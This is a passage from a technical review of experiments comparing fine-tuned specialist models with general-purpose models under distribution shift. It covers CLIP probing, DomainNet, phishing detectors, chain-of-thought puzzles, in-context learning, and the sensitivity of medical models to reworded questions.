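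The 7-point average depends heavily on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where probing led by 18 to 24 points. Its average lead over the other seven shifts was 1.2 points. The ten shifts are not independent trials, because they involve only six fine-tuning datasets. The gap also varies with the network and training recipe. On ImageNet-R, Wortsman and colleagues' model with a retrained final layer beat their fully fine-tuned one by 5.5 points, compared with 18.2 here.

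Better settings for full fine-tuning recovered only a little of the loss. When Kumar and colleagues chose each method's settings on the shifted data, an advantage a real developer wouldn't have, average accuracy rose to 61.3 per cent for full fine-tuning and 67.1 per cent for probing. Full fine-tuning took the lead on the satellite images, but the winner stayed the same on the other datasets.

LP-FT had the highest average accuracy both in-distribution (85.7) and under shift (68.9), where it beat full fine-tuning by 10 points with about the same amount of compute. Its advantage under shift did not come only from being a better classifier in general. At a point in training where both methods had 97.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 90.2 on STL and full fine-tuning 81.8. On Entity-30, however, LP-FT averaged 0.9 points lower than probing alone, which is within the margin of error.

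The results also changed as the theory predicts when the pretrained features were worse. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues replaced the pretrained network with an earlier version that was 10 per cent less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning then scored 71 per cent on the unfamiliar animals and probing scored 66 per cent, reversing the earlier order.

This experiment doesn't include the base model used zero-shot. Several of the networks were pretrained on images without captions, so they had no ready-made classifier to test. Probing's lead therefore doesn't show that either kind of specialized model is worse than a general-purpose one. The CLIP experiment on ImageNet did include the base model, and there the version with a retrained final layer performed closer to zero-shot CLIP under shift than to the fully fine-tuned model.

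### A 2025 study with the opposite result

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, compared seven fine-tuning methods on DomainNet. They used a vision transformer, ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,843 classes). They fine-tuned it on one of DomainNet's six domains (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos or sketches) and tested it on the others. Linear probing had the lowest robustness score, 61 per cent, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73 per cent. The other five methods, including LoRA, were close to full fine-tuning. Scores rose early in training, levelled off, and declined slightly after convergence.

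Kumar and colleagues had found a 24-point lead for probing on the same collection, so the conflict is sharp. The type of network probably doesn't explain it, because Kumar and colleagues also ran a vision transformer, CLIP ViT-B/16, on Living-17, and probing still won under shift by 87.6 to 81.5. The choice of stopping point probably doesn't explain it either. Li and colleagues report each model's highest robustness during training, which could favor full fine-tuning if its robustness later declined. But when Kumar and colleagues gave both methods a comparable advantage on DomainNet, probing still led by 79.9 to 59.4.

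The difference in pretraining is the most likely explanation. CLIP had learned from a huge range of web images, including drawings, whereas ImageNet-21k consists mainly of real-world images, so probing probably had weaker features to work with. Kumar and colleagues had written that they would not necessarily expect probing to do better than fine-tuning on DomainNet after pretraining on ImageNet alone. They also swapped the pretrained network on Living-17 while keeping everything else the same, and showed that weaker features can reverse which method does better.

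The amount of fine-tuning data probably matters as well. Kumar and colleagues trained on about 20,000 sketches from a cleaned-up set of 40 classes. Even on new sketches, full fine-tuning scored 84.5 and probing scored 89.4, and they suspected that the training set was too small. Li and colleagues used a much larger version of DomainNet, with about 587,000 images. So the 24-point gap may partly reflect a shortage of data rather than the shift. Running both pretrained networks on the same version of DomainNet would separate these explanations, but neither group did so.

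Li and colleagues' numbers also call for some caution. They give no formula for their robustness score, so it may not be plain accuracy on the unseen domains. Networks fine-tuned on quick drawings scored 72 per cent and those fine-tuned on real photos 64, although the photos are closest to the pretraining data. The tests may explain more of this gap than the training does, since networks fine-tuned on photos have to classify quick drawings and those fine-tuned on quick drawings do not. The comparison between methods avoids this problem, because every method was evaluated on the same combinations of domains.

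Li and colleagues' result is good evidence against assuming that linear probing is generally the robust choice. It doesn't contradict the CLIP results on ImageNet, because the experiment again has no zero-shot baseline, and a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has no caption-based classifier to provide one. Although the paper is from 2025, it doesn't test newer vision models, since ViT-Base is from the same generation as CLIP.

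### Variety in the training data

If narrow data cause the loss of robustness, broader data should reduce it. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness peaked higher during fine-tuning when the pretraining data were larger and more varied. Some of their networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then trained on the narrower, thousand-class ImageNet before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Their effective robustness peaked about a point lower than that of networks that skipped the intermediate step.

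Lin and Heckel trained MRI networks on 13 datasets together, which covered several body parts, scanner makers and magnetic field strengths, and compared them with networks trained only on the knee or brain scans of fastMRI, the most widely used collection. The networks trained on all 13 datasets did clearly better on four datasets that neither kind had trained on, and equally well on fastMRI scans. This held for three different network designs. Lin and Heckel didn't fine-tune a base model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a broadly trained model later trains on narrow data.

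The broad training set was also bigger, with 413,000 image slices against about 100,000 for the fastMRI brain scans and 42,000 for the knees, but size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In smaller experiments, Lin and Heckel plotted performance on unfamiliar scans against performance on familiar ones, including networks trained on a quarter of the data. Networks with varied training data did better on unfamiliar scans than the trend for networks trained on the single most useful type of scan would predict. Earlier work on ImageNet, which Andreassen and colleagues cite, likewise found that changing the amount of training data from one source has no effect on effective robustness.

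In these tests, a network trained on both knees and brains did as well on each as a network trained on that body part alone, even when the combined training set was cut in half. Training only on knees therefore gave no advantage, whereas fine-tuning raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by nearly 10 points. One difference is that the joint network had trained on plenty of knee scans, while zero-shot CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labels.

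Lin and Heckel also found that networks trained on about 4,500 brain images without any disease reconstructed diseased areas as accurately as networks that had also trained on images of disease. For the harder shifts, reconstruction quality correlated strongly with how closely the new scans resembled their nearest matches in the training set. A varied training set makes a close match more likely, but training on varied data often worked less well than training on the new type of scan.

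## Experiments on language models tested on new data for the same task

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it worse at sketches and paintings, but results for language models are more mixed. When researchers fine-tune a language model on one dataset and test it on another for the same task, it often matches or beats its base model if the answer is a label, but often does worse if the answer is a piece of writing. The evidence for the stronger claim, that a general-purpose model shown a few worked examples beats a fine-tuned model on changed inputs, comes largely from comparisons between models of very different sizes.

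### Phishing detectors trained on one email collection or three

In their January 2026 phishing study, Bobe and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and a Mistral model (12 billion), using a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory. They trained one copy of each model only on Enron emails. They trained a second copy, which they call a "generalist", on Enron, the phishing corpus from around 2020 and SpamAssassin, a set of about 6,600 emails that range from technical mailing lists to personal messages.

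Their main score, weighted F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each label, it combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that label) with recall (the share of emails that should get the label and do), then averages the results over the two labels.

| Model | Enron test: base model, zero-shot | Enron test: trained on Enron | Mixed test: base model, zero-shot | Mixed test: trained on all three |
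|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Llama gained 0.34 from training on Enron alone but only 0.08 from training on all three collections. Gemma gained 0.13 from Enron alone and 0.41 from all three. Mistral ended above 0.8 with either training set.

Bobe and colleagues attribute these differences to architecture, but the evidence is thin. They used one training configuration for all three models, and it may have suited some better than others. Gemma's Enron-only score is especially odd, because Gemma trained on tens of thousands of Enron emails and then scored 0.60 on more Enron emails. It failed to learn its training task, which is a different problem from failing to generalise.

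The table also lacks the comparison needed to measure robustness. Bobe and colleagues set out to test every model on all three collections, but the table gives scores for the Enron-only models only on Enron emails. These scores don't show how much those models' performance drops on newer phishing emails.

The labels may be unreliable too. Bobe and colleagues had the broadly trained Gemma flag every email where it disagreed with the label at more than 91 per cent confidence. It flagged 17 per cent of Enron, 22 per cent of the 2020 corpus and 1 per cent of SpamAssassin, or 18 per cent overall. Some of the flagged labels are wrong, such as the one marking a "Nigerian prince" scam in SpamAssassin as legitimate. But the overall rate is hard to reconcile with Gemma's 91 per cent agreement with the labels on the mixed test, unless more than half of the test emails came from SpamAssassin, the smallest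 collection. Bobe and colleagues say that people need to check the flags.

They also used SHAP, a method that estimates how far each word pushes a model towards one label or the other. Gemma passed a security newsletter as legitimate, with "Security" and "Industry News" outweighing "FREE" and "SPONSOR". Bobe and colleagues attribute this tendency to the formal style of the Enron emails, but the model they examined was trained on all three collections, so the extra variety had not removed it. Training the broad models to list warning signs before giving a verdict lowered accuracy from 0.68 to 0.57 for Llama, from 0.91 to 0.75 for Gemma and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Mistral.

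### Puzzles made of familiar steps in new combinations

Email collections differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what changed between them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoid this problem by using artificial puzzles. Each puzzle pairs a short string of letters with codes for the operations to perform on it. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model writes out the intermediate string and then the answer. This is a simple case of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering.

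Most of the experiments use networks trained from scratch, but two use pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned these for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3.1 million examples counting repeats, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Their description of the settings doesn't state whether they changed all the weights or used LoRA, so the results can't be credited to either method. The percentages of puzzles with every step and the answer exactly right were:

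| Test puzzles | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations of operations as in training | 100 | 100 |
| New combinations of familiar operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One familiar and one unfamiliar operation | 0 | 0 |
| One operation, after training on two | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations, after training on two | 0 | 0.26 |
| Familiar puzzles with 5 per cent noise | 32.30 | 9.96 |

Noise can erase a letter on which the answer depends, so some of the loss in the last row was unavoidable. This does not explain the losses in the other rows.

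The networks trained from scratch show how the failure happens. One was trained on every pair of operations except moving the first letter to the end twice. On that pair it always wrote the correct intermediate string, but then applied the alphabet shift instead of moving the first letter again, and got 99.99 per cent of the answers wrong. It was right only when both operations happened to give the same result, as with ANAN, which either one turns into NANA. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006 per cent, which rounds to the reported 0.01.

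These results provide little evidence about whether fine-tuning damages a model. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained models answered the puzzles at random, as one would expect when nothing in the prompt explains the codes, so a specialist that scores zero on new combinations has not lost an ability its base model had. The experiment does show that a model, even one with 14 billion weights, can score perfectly on familiar data and have no ability at all on a closely related case. Closing the gap can also take little extra training once someone knows about it. The networks trained from scratch quickly learned the missing combination during further training in which only about 0.015 per cent of the examples showed it.

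Zhao and colleagues support their account with a bound on the error under shift. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R_test ≤ R_train + 2M · TV + M · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and R_test is the expected loss on the new data. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between an event's probability under one data source and its probability under the other. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never overlap.

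The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so it can't predict failure. For a combination that never occurs in training, TV is 1 and the limit is at least 2M, but the loss can never exceed M. A model that solved every new puzzle would satisfy the bound too. The last term also requires a model chosen independently of the n examples, but these models were trained on them. The argument therefore depends on the experiments.

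### Labels and written answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, ran the most useful matched comparison on ordinary language tasks. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples of one task, then compared it with the unmodified model on other datasets for the same task.

| Task | Fine-tuning data | New data | Fine-tuned model compared with its base |
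|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | Amazon | SST2, Yelp | About level |
| Spotting paraphrases | PAWS | QQP, STS-B | Better |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | MNLI | RTE, GPTNLI | Better |
| Writing summaries | XSum | PeerRead, CNN/DailyMail | Worse |
| Writing a question to fit an answer | SocialQA | TweetQA, SciQA | Worse |

Llama 2 was already good at judging reviews, so fine-tuning could add little. On the writing tasks, the base model needed worked examples in the prompt to perform at all. It outperformed the fine-tuned model regardless of how many examples the prompt contained, and a larger fine-tuning set didn't help on three of the four new datasets.

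Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the range of possible answers. "Positive" and "negative" mean the same thing in every review collection, but a good summary in one collection may look very different from one in another. Their scoring probably widens the gap. For labels, they compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a model could not lose marks for format. For writing, they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text reappears, in order, in the model's output. A model that has learned the length and style of XSum summaries will score lower when the references follow another style, even if its summaries are accurate.

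The learning rate may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues used 0.002, twenty times the rate in the phishing and puzzle experiments. High rates considerably reduced CLIP's accuracy under shift, and Llama 2 might have lost less accuracy with a lower rate.

Yang and colleagues improved results on writing tasks by putting one or two worked examples into each fine-tuning prompt, so that the model practised the task in the same form as in-context learning. On PeerRead, the model trained with one example per prompt beat both the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. On SciQA, training with two examples beat ordinary fine-tuning but still fell short of the base model. The average change in the weights was also smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning, by about 20 per cent on XSum and 7 per cent on SocialQA. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept more of its general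 knowledge, though two measurements aren't enough to establish that the smaller change caused the better scores.

Classifiers fine-tuned with worked examples in the prompt did worse than classifiers fine-tuned the ordinary way. The worked examples for a classification task contain all the possible labels, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to copy from them instead of reading the text.

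### The dispute over in-context learning

Much of the belief that narrowly fine-tuned models do worse than general-purpose models when inputs change comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023 that compared fine-tuning with in-context learning. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in their review of earlier work in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. Citing Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, they write that domain-specific models do better on in-distribution examples but lose that advantage on other data, where in-context learning holds up better. Their own experiments don't test this, since they give general models arithmetic problems with changed numbers.

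Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark of five tasks, each with one dataset for training and three for testing under shift. They first trained T5-large, a language model from Google, on 30,000 Amazon reviews and tested it on other datasets. It scored 90.9 per cent on Amazon, 92.7 on film reviews from IMDb and 89.3 on Yelp, but 75.2 on SST, another set of film reviews, 49.9 on tweets and 47.4 on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model.

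Yuan and colleagues wanted hard tests, so they gave priority to the datasets on which the fine-tuned model's performance dropped the most. Their benchmark kept SST, the tweets and DynaSent and left out IMDb and Yelp. This selection biases later comparisons in favor of any general model that played no part in it. The same problem affects comparisons with CLIP on ImageNet-A.

Yuan and colleagues also compared methods using models of very different sizes: T0 and T5 models with 3 billion weights, LLaMA, and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. They concluded that fine-tuned domain-specific models are preferable when there is plenty of in-distribution data, and that large models with in-context learning are preferable for shifted data. This was reasonable advice for someone choosing among those models in 2023, but the sizes were too unequal for the comparison to show that fine-tuning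 caused the loss of performance on shifted data.

Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, training steps, number of examples and number of trainable weights, and plotted scores on shifted data against in-distribution scores. For sentiment, name recognition and most of the toxicity tests, the points fell on a straight line with a slope below one, so the drop grew as models improved. For question answering, the line bent upwards. On one test of inference between sentences, accuracy on the adversarial set ANLI first fell and then rose as accuracy on the in-distribution set, MNLI, improved. The plots use raw scores, so the question-answering curve might straighten on the logit scale used for effective robustness. The fall and rise on ANLI would remain, although accuracy there stayed between roughly 28 and 38 per cent, close to guessing among three labels. These results suggest that a single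 fitted trend is a less reliable baseline for measuring robustness on language tasks than on ImageNet.

Two other comparisons had the same imbalance in model size. Si and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million weights, with GPT-3, which has 500 times as many. Awadalla and colleagues also found in-context learning more robust for question answering, but their fine-tuned models had at most 1.5 billion weights.

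In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) gave seven of Meta's OPT models the same 16 examples, either as fine-tuning data or as worked examples in the prompt. The models had 125 million to 30 billion weights and identical pretraining data. The fine-tuning kept the pretrained output layer and trained each model to answer "Yes" or "No".

The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models learned from RTE or MNLI and were then tested on HANS, a dataset built to detect reliance on shared words. For instance, "The lawyer thanked the judge" reuses words from "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" but doesn't follow from it. The table shows how many percentage points better fine-tuning did than in-context learning on HANS, averaged over ten draws of the examples. Negative numbers mean in-context learning did better.

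| Weights | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat in-context learning at the two middle model sizes and matched it at the largest. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning at 30 billion weights, which overstates these results. The small gaps at 2.7 billion and below mean little, because models of those sizes mostly did no better than always giving the same answer. In a repeat on RTE with Pythia, another family of models, fine-tuning led by 8 points at 6.9 billion weights and 6 points at 12 billion.

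The same data lead to the earlier conclusion if the compared models differ in size. On RTE, the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model trailed the 30-billion-parameter model with in-context learning by 8 points, although it led its own base model by 3. Someone who compared only the fine-tuned model with the larger one would have attributed the gap to fine-tuning instead of size.

Results also depended on how the researchers chose the final checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Only the largest fine-tuned models did well on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint by in-distribution accuracy, but smaller models also did well when they chose it by accuracy on HANS. For a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on just 50 HANS examples had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the whole set. A company could likewise use 50 labeled emails from a newly acquired business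 to choose a checkpoint, provided the training run had produced a good one.

Most specialist models train on far more than sixteen examples. Mosbach and colleagues trained on up to 128, and the larger models kept improving on HANS. Yang and colleagues' results for labels point the same way with thousands of examples. In-context learning was limited partly because OPT could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and 32 examples from RTE would not fit. Current models accept much longer prompts, so a fair repeat would give in-context learning far more examples than in 2023. HANS also tests for only one narrow weakness. On the paraphrase task, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat the majority baseline even in-distribution, so that part of the study settled nothing about robustness.

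### From matched pairs to frontier models

A matched pair can show whether fine-tuning helped or harmed one model on the shifted data. But a specialist that beats its base model may still lose to a frontier generalist, because on any shifted test

specialist − frontier = (specialist − its base) − (frontier − the specialist's base)

A matched pair measures only the first bracket. In the OPT figures, the second bracket can reverse the result if the 30-billion-parameter model stands in for the frontier. On RTE, the sum is 3 − 11 = −8 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model and 11 − 8 = +3 for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model still does better than the larger model.

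These experiments don't show how robust the general-purpose frontier models of 2026 are when inputs change, because the general-purpose models tested were open models with at most 30 billion weights and OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 period. Llama, Gemma and Mistral all had zero-shot scores below 0.5 on Enron, but we can't tell from those scores how well a much stronger model would sort the same emails.

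The first bracket may also change with the size of the base model. In OPT, fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning disappeared at 30 billion weights, which might mean that large models gain less from fine-tuning, or only that 16 examples were too few to help a model that size. Testing this at the frontier would require a matched pair made from a frontier model, which outside researchers usually can't build because developers of closed models don't release the weights. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service, but Mosbach and colleagues left GPT-3 out of their experiments because they could not tell what method OpenAI's service used.

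## Tests with reworded questions

If two versions of a question mean the same thing and a model answers them differently, at least one answer must be wrong. Specialist models could do better or worse than general-purpose models on this kind of test. A medical model was trained on many descriptions of the same condition, which may help, but it may also have come to rely on the phrasing in that data.

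### How a clinical study measured instability

In their May 2026 study, Alkaeed and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which uses material from the US medical licensing examination, and 100 from DiagnosisQA, another medical question set. They used GPT-4o-mini to reword each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. The answer options stayed the same.

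Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the filter, which required at least two of three language-inference models to give a probability of 0.85 or more that the original and reworded questions implied each other. Later checks left 1,761, almost nine per question. The filter probably also removed some valid rewordings that language models have trouble recognising, so the test may understate how unstable the models are.

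Alkaeed and colleagues tested seven general and nine medical models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A to E, so no model could lose marks for format. This avoids a problem in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026), where the only medical model, Meditron-7B, gave unusable answers to 99 per cent of prompts from one dataset. Meditron-7B's lack of instruction tuning, rather than sensitivity to rewording, could explain that failure.

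Let V(p) be the set of approved rewordings of a question p, M(p) the model's answer, and C(p) the probability it gives to that answer. The study uses three measures:

MVS(p) = (1/|V(p)|) · Σ 1[M(p) ≠ M(p′)]

ΔC(p) = (1/|V(p)|) · Σ |C(p) − C(p′)|

WCI(p) = s_best(p) − s_worst(p)

The sums run over the rewordings p′ in V(p). MVS, or meaning-preserving variation sensitivity, is the share of rewordings that change the answer. ΔC is the average change in confidence. WCI, or worst-case instability, is based on scores of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. s_best and s_worst are the highest and lowest scores over the original and all its rewordings, so WCI is 1 if the model gets some versions right and others wrong, and 0 otherwise. Each model's score is an average over questions.

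Here is an invented question with four rewordings, for which the correct answer is B:

| Model | Original | Four rewordings | MVS | ΔC | WCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B (0.80) | B (0.70), B (0.90), C (0.50), B (0.80) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Second | C (0.60) | D (0.50), E (0.40), C (0.60), A (0.50) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Third | C (0.90) | C (0.90) each time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third model is perfectly stable and always wrong. Real models can also be consistently wrong on many questions. Hariprasad found that Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, gave the same wrong answer to 77 of 200 MedQA questions under all five prompt styles. WCI also tends to make weak models look better, because they have few correct answers to lose. On MedQA, Alkaeed and colleagues found the lowest WCI, 15 per cent, in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights that got only 29 per cent of the original questions right,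 and the highest, 37 per cent, in the most accurate model, Qwen 3 Biomedical.

### Medical models and their general counterparts

Alkaeed and colleagues matched seven medical models with general models of the same family and size. In the table, a positive difference in MVS means the medical model changed its answer more often.

| General model / medical model | DiagnosisQA accuracy | MedQA accuracy | MVS difference, DiagnosisQA | MVS difference, MedQA |
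|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B / MedQwen 2.5 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.29 | +0.009 | +0.026 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B / MedQwen 2.5 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.40 / 0.40 | −0.001 | +0.003 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B / MedQwen 2.5 | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.49 / 0.52 | −0.013 | +0.052 |
| Qwen 3 8B / Qwen 3 Biomedical | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.72 | −0.010 | +0.039 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B / MedLLaMA 3.2 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.55 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
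| LLaMA 3.1 8B / MedLLaMA 3 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.51 | +0.027 | +0.038 |
| Mistral 7B / BioMistral | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.36 | −0.022 | −0.004 |

Medical training did not reliably improve accuracy, even on the original wording. Only Qwen 3 Biomedical improved much, gaining 16 points on MedQA. MedLLaMA 3 did much worse than LLaMA 3.1, but judging by its name it was built on an earlier Llama, so some of that gap may come from the base model. The two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models have identical accuracy and nearly identical instability. Medical training seems to have changed the model very little, so the pair is weak evidence about specialisation.

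The differences in instability are small. On DiagnosisQA, the medical model was less stable in three pairs and more stable in four. On MedQA, it was less stable in six of the seven pairs, by 2.5 percentage points on average, or one extra changed answer in forty rewordings. If medical training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to one would still occur by chance about one time in eight.

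Of the 14 differences in MVS, only the one for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair on MedQA was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so chance alone would be expected to produce about one such result.

The main results come from models whose weights were compressed to four bits each. Alkaeed and colleagues reran the eight largest models in these pairs at 16 bits, and some differences in stability changed by more than their original size. On MedQA, Qwen 3 Biomedical went from less stable than Qwen 3 to slightly more stable (0.12 against 0.14). On DiagnosisQA, MedLLaMA 3's disadvantage grew from 0.03 to 0.07. MedQwen 2.5 7B was still less stable than its counterpart on MedQA (0.13 against 0.07), but it was more stable on DiagnosisQA (0.06 against 0.10).

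For both groups of models, the effect depended on the kind of rewording. Changing how the question was framed was among the most disruptive edits, and so was replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, especially on MedQA. Expanding or shortening abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice usually had little effect.

Confidence was a poor indicator of unstable answers, since models often changed an answer while their confidence stayed about the same. Medical training affected how much confidence changed. Six of the 14 differences in ΔC had p-values below 0.05, but the medical model's confidence was steadier in three of them and less steady in the other three.

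### Ordinary words mistaken for jargon

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text, on two vocabulary tasks. If medical training teaches a model medical vocabulary, UltraMedical should do better on them. In the first task, the models picked the definition of a term from five options, given a sentence from a health record. In the second, they decided whether a word in such a sentence was jargon, meaning a term that a layperson probably wouldn't understand.

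The general model scored higher on both tasks. On definitions it scored 76.1 per cent against the fine-tuned model's 74.1, a difference within the margin of error. On spotting jargon it scored 58.8 against 53.1, a clear difference, although guessing would have scored 50 because half the test words were jargon.

UltraMedical tended to label ordinary words as jargon. It did this in 367 of the 368 test items that it got wrong and the general model got right, with words such as "tablet" and "addiction". The general model tended to miss real jargon, as it did in 196 of the 197 items that only it got wrong. UltraMedical was also overconfident on both tasks, with high-confidence answers that were right less often than its stated probabilities implied.

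To find the cause, Keng and Sun split each model's output into contributions from its parts. These are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's representation separately. The score for each permitted answer is a sum:

logits = Σⱼ wⱼ (U_Y · Cⱼ)

Cⱼ is the output of part j, U_Y is the section of the output layer that scores the permitted answers, and wⱼ is a multiplier that is 1 in the ordinary model. Suppose one attention head adds 1.5 to the score for "jargon" relative to "not jargon", and all the other parts together subtract 0.8. The total is +0.7, so the model answers "jargon". Setting that head's multiplier to zero changes the total to −0.8, so the model answers "not jargon".

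The parts that worked best on their own were largely the same in both models. A rank correlation that gives most weight to the top of the list was 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for spotting jargon, where 1 means identical rankings. Keng and Sun conclude that fine-tuning left the medical knowledge where it was and amplified parts that already favored the answer "jargon". The two-input network in the theory of feature distortion failed similarly, because it kept a useful feature but applied it at the wrong strength.

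They then froze both models and trained only the multipliers, on 1,200 examples. For UltraMedical, the multipliers of one attention head and one MLP block fell almost to zero. Both parts were among the best at choosing definitions, but they made the model worse at spotting jargon. UltraMedical's accuracy at spotting jargon rose from 53.1 to 56.1 per cent, closing about half the gap to the general model's original score. The same procedure lowered the general model's score by a point.

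This account of the mechanism is plausible but incomplete. The sum captures only what each part adds directly to the output, but a part can also affect the output by changing the input to later layers. The jargon task also seems to have used the letter A for "jargon" and B for "not jargon" throughout, so a general preference for A would produce some of the same errors. Keng and Sun tried to fine-tune their own medical model so they could control the training, but it wasn't reliable enough to use. Their result therefore comes from one medical model and may be due to how that model was trained.

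The study also didn't test reworded questions. A model that treats most words in a medical record as technical might well make mistakes on plainly worded questions.

### Fine-tuning that makes models steadier

Some fine-tuning reduces sensitivity to wording. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a scan shows a collapsed lung, and then reworded the questions. They tested Google's medical model MedGemma-4B and two versions of it fine-tuned with LoRA, one on layers 15 to 19 only and the other on all 34 layers. The table gives accuracy and the percentage of rewordings that flipped the answer.

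| Model | Boston scans: accuracy / flips | Spanish scans: accuracy / flips | Vietnamese scans: accuracy / flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3 / 6.7 | 59.0 / 13.1 | 57.2 / 12.7 |
| LoRA on layers 15–19 | 89.9 / 4.2 | 82.1 / 7.5 | 74.7 / 8.5 |
| LoRA on all layers | 84.3 / 3.3 | 40.0 / 10.3 | 53.5 / 5.8 |

Both LoRA versions changed their answers to reworded questions less often than MedGemma-4B did in all three countries. But the version with changes to every layer was 19 points less accurate on the Spanish scans, so a model can become both more consistent when questions are reworded and less accurate on new data.

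A model that answers consistently may also be ignoring the scan. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank grey images, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time and MedGemma-4B 66 per cent. On those questions, the larger model's flip rate was 9.4 per cent, about half the smaller model's 18.2 per cent. Some of the larger model's consistency evidently came from relying on the text alone.

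Training can also target consistency directly. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained MedGemma-4B with a loss that rewarded answering correctly and giving the same answer when a question was reworded. Without the reward for correctness, a model could do well by always answering "no". Consistency improved on scans from Boston and Spain.

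Outside medicine, *RoParQ* (2025) fine-tuned small open models to answer reworded questions consistently, and they often came close to the consistency of much larger models in the same family. One of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B, lost a little accuracy on mathematics.

### How much of the claim survives

Rewording can affect both specialist and general models, and specialists are not consistently more sensitive to it. Medical models changed their answers slightly more often than their counterparts on one dataset and about equally often on the other. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that two general 7-billion-parameter models lost accuracy on reworded school science questions, which he attributes partly to memorised test items.

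The evidence does support a narrower claim, that medical fine-tuning doesn't reliably make a model more consistent when questions are reworded, and that a given medical model can be less consistent or more overconfident than the general-purpose model it is compared with.

A specialist can also be the better choice despite being less stable. Rewording can't change a model's accuracy by more than its MVS, because accuracy changes only when answers change. On MedQA, Qwen 3 Biomedical led Qwen 3 by 16 points on the original questions, and their MVS scores were about 0.16 and 0.12, respectively. If every changed answer went from right to wrong for the specialist and from wrong to right for Qwen 3, the gap would shift by about 28 points and the specialist would lose its lead. But answers change in both directions, so the specialist very probably keeps most of its lead.

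Neither Barker and colleagues' study using arithmetic problems nor Seegmiller and Preum's tests on new users' requests compared a fine-tuned model with a general one, so neither helps to show which is more robust.

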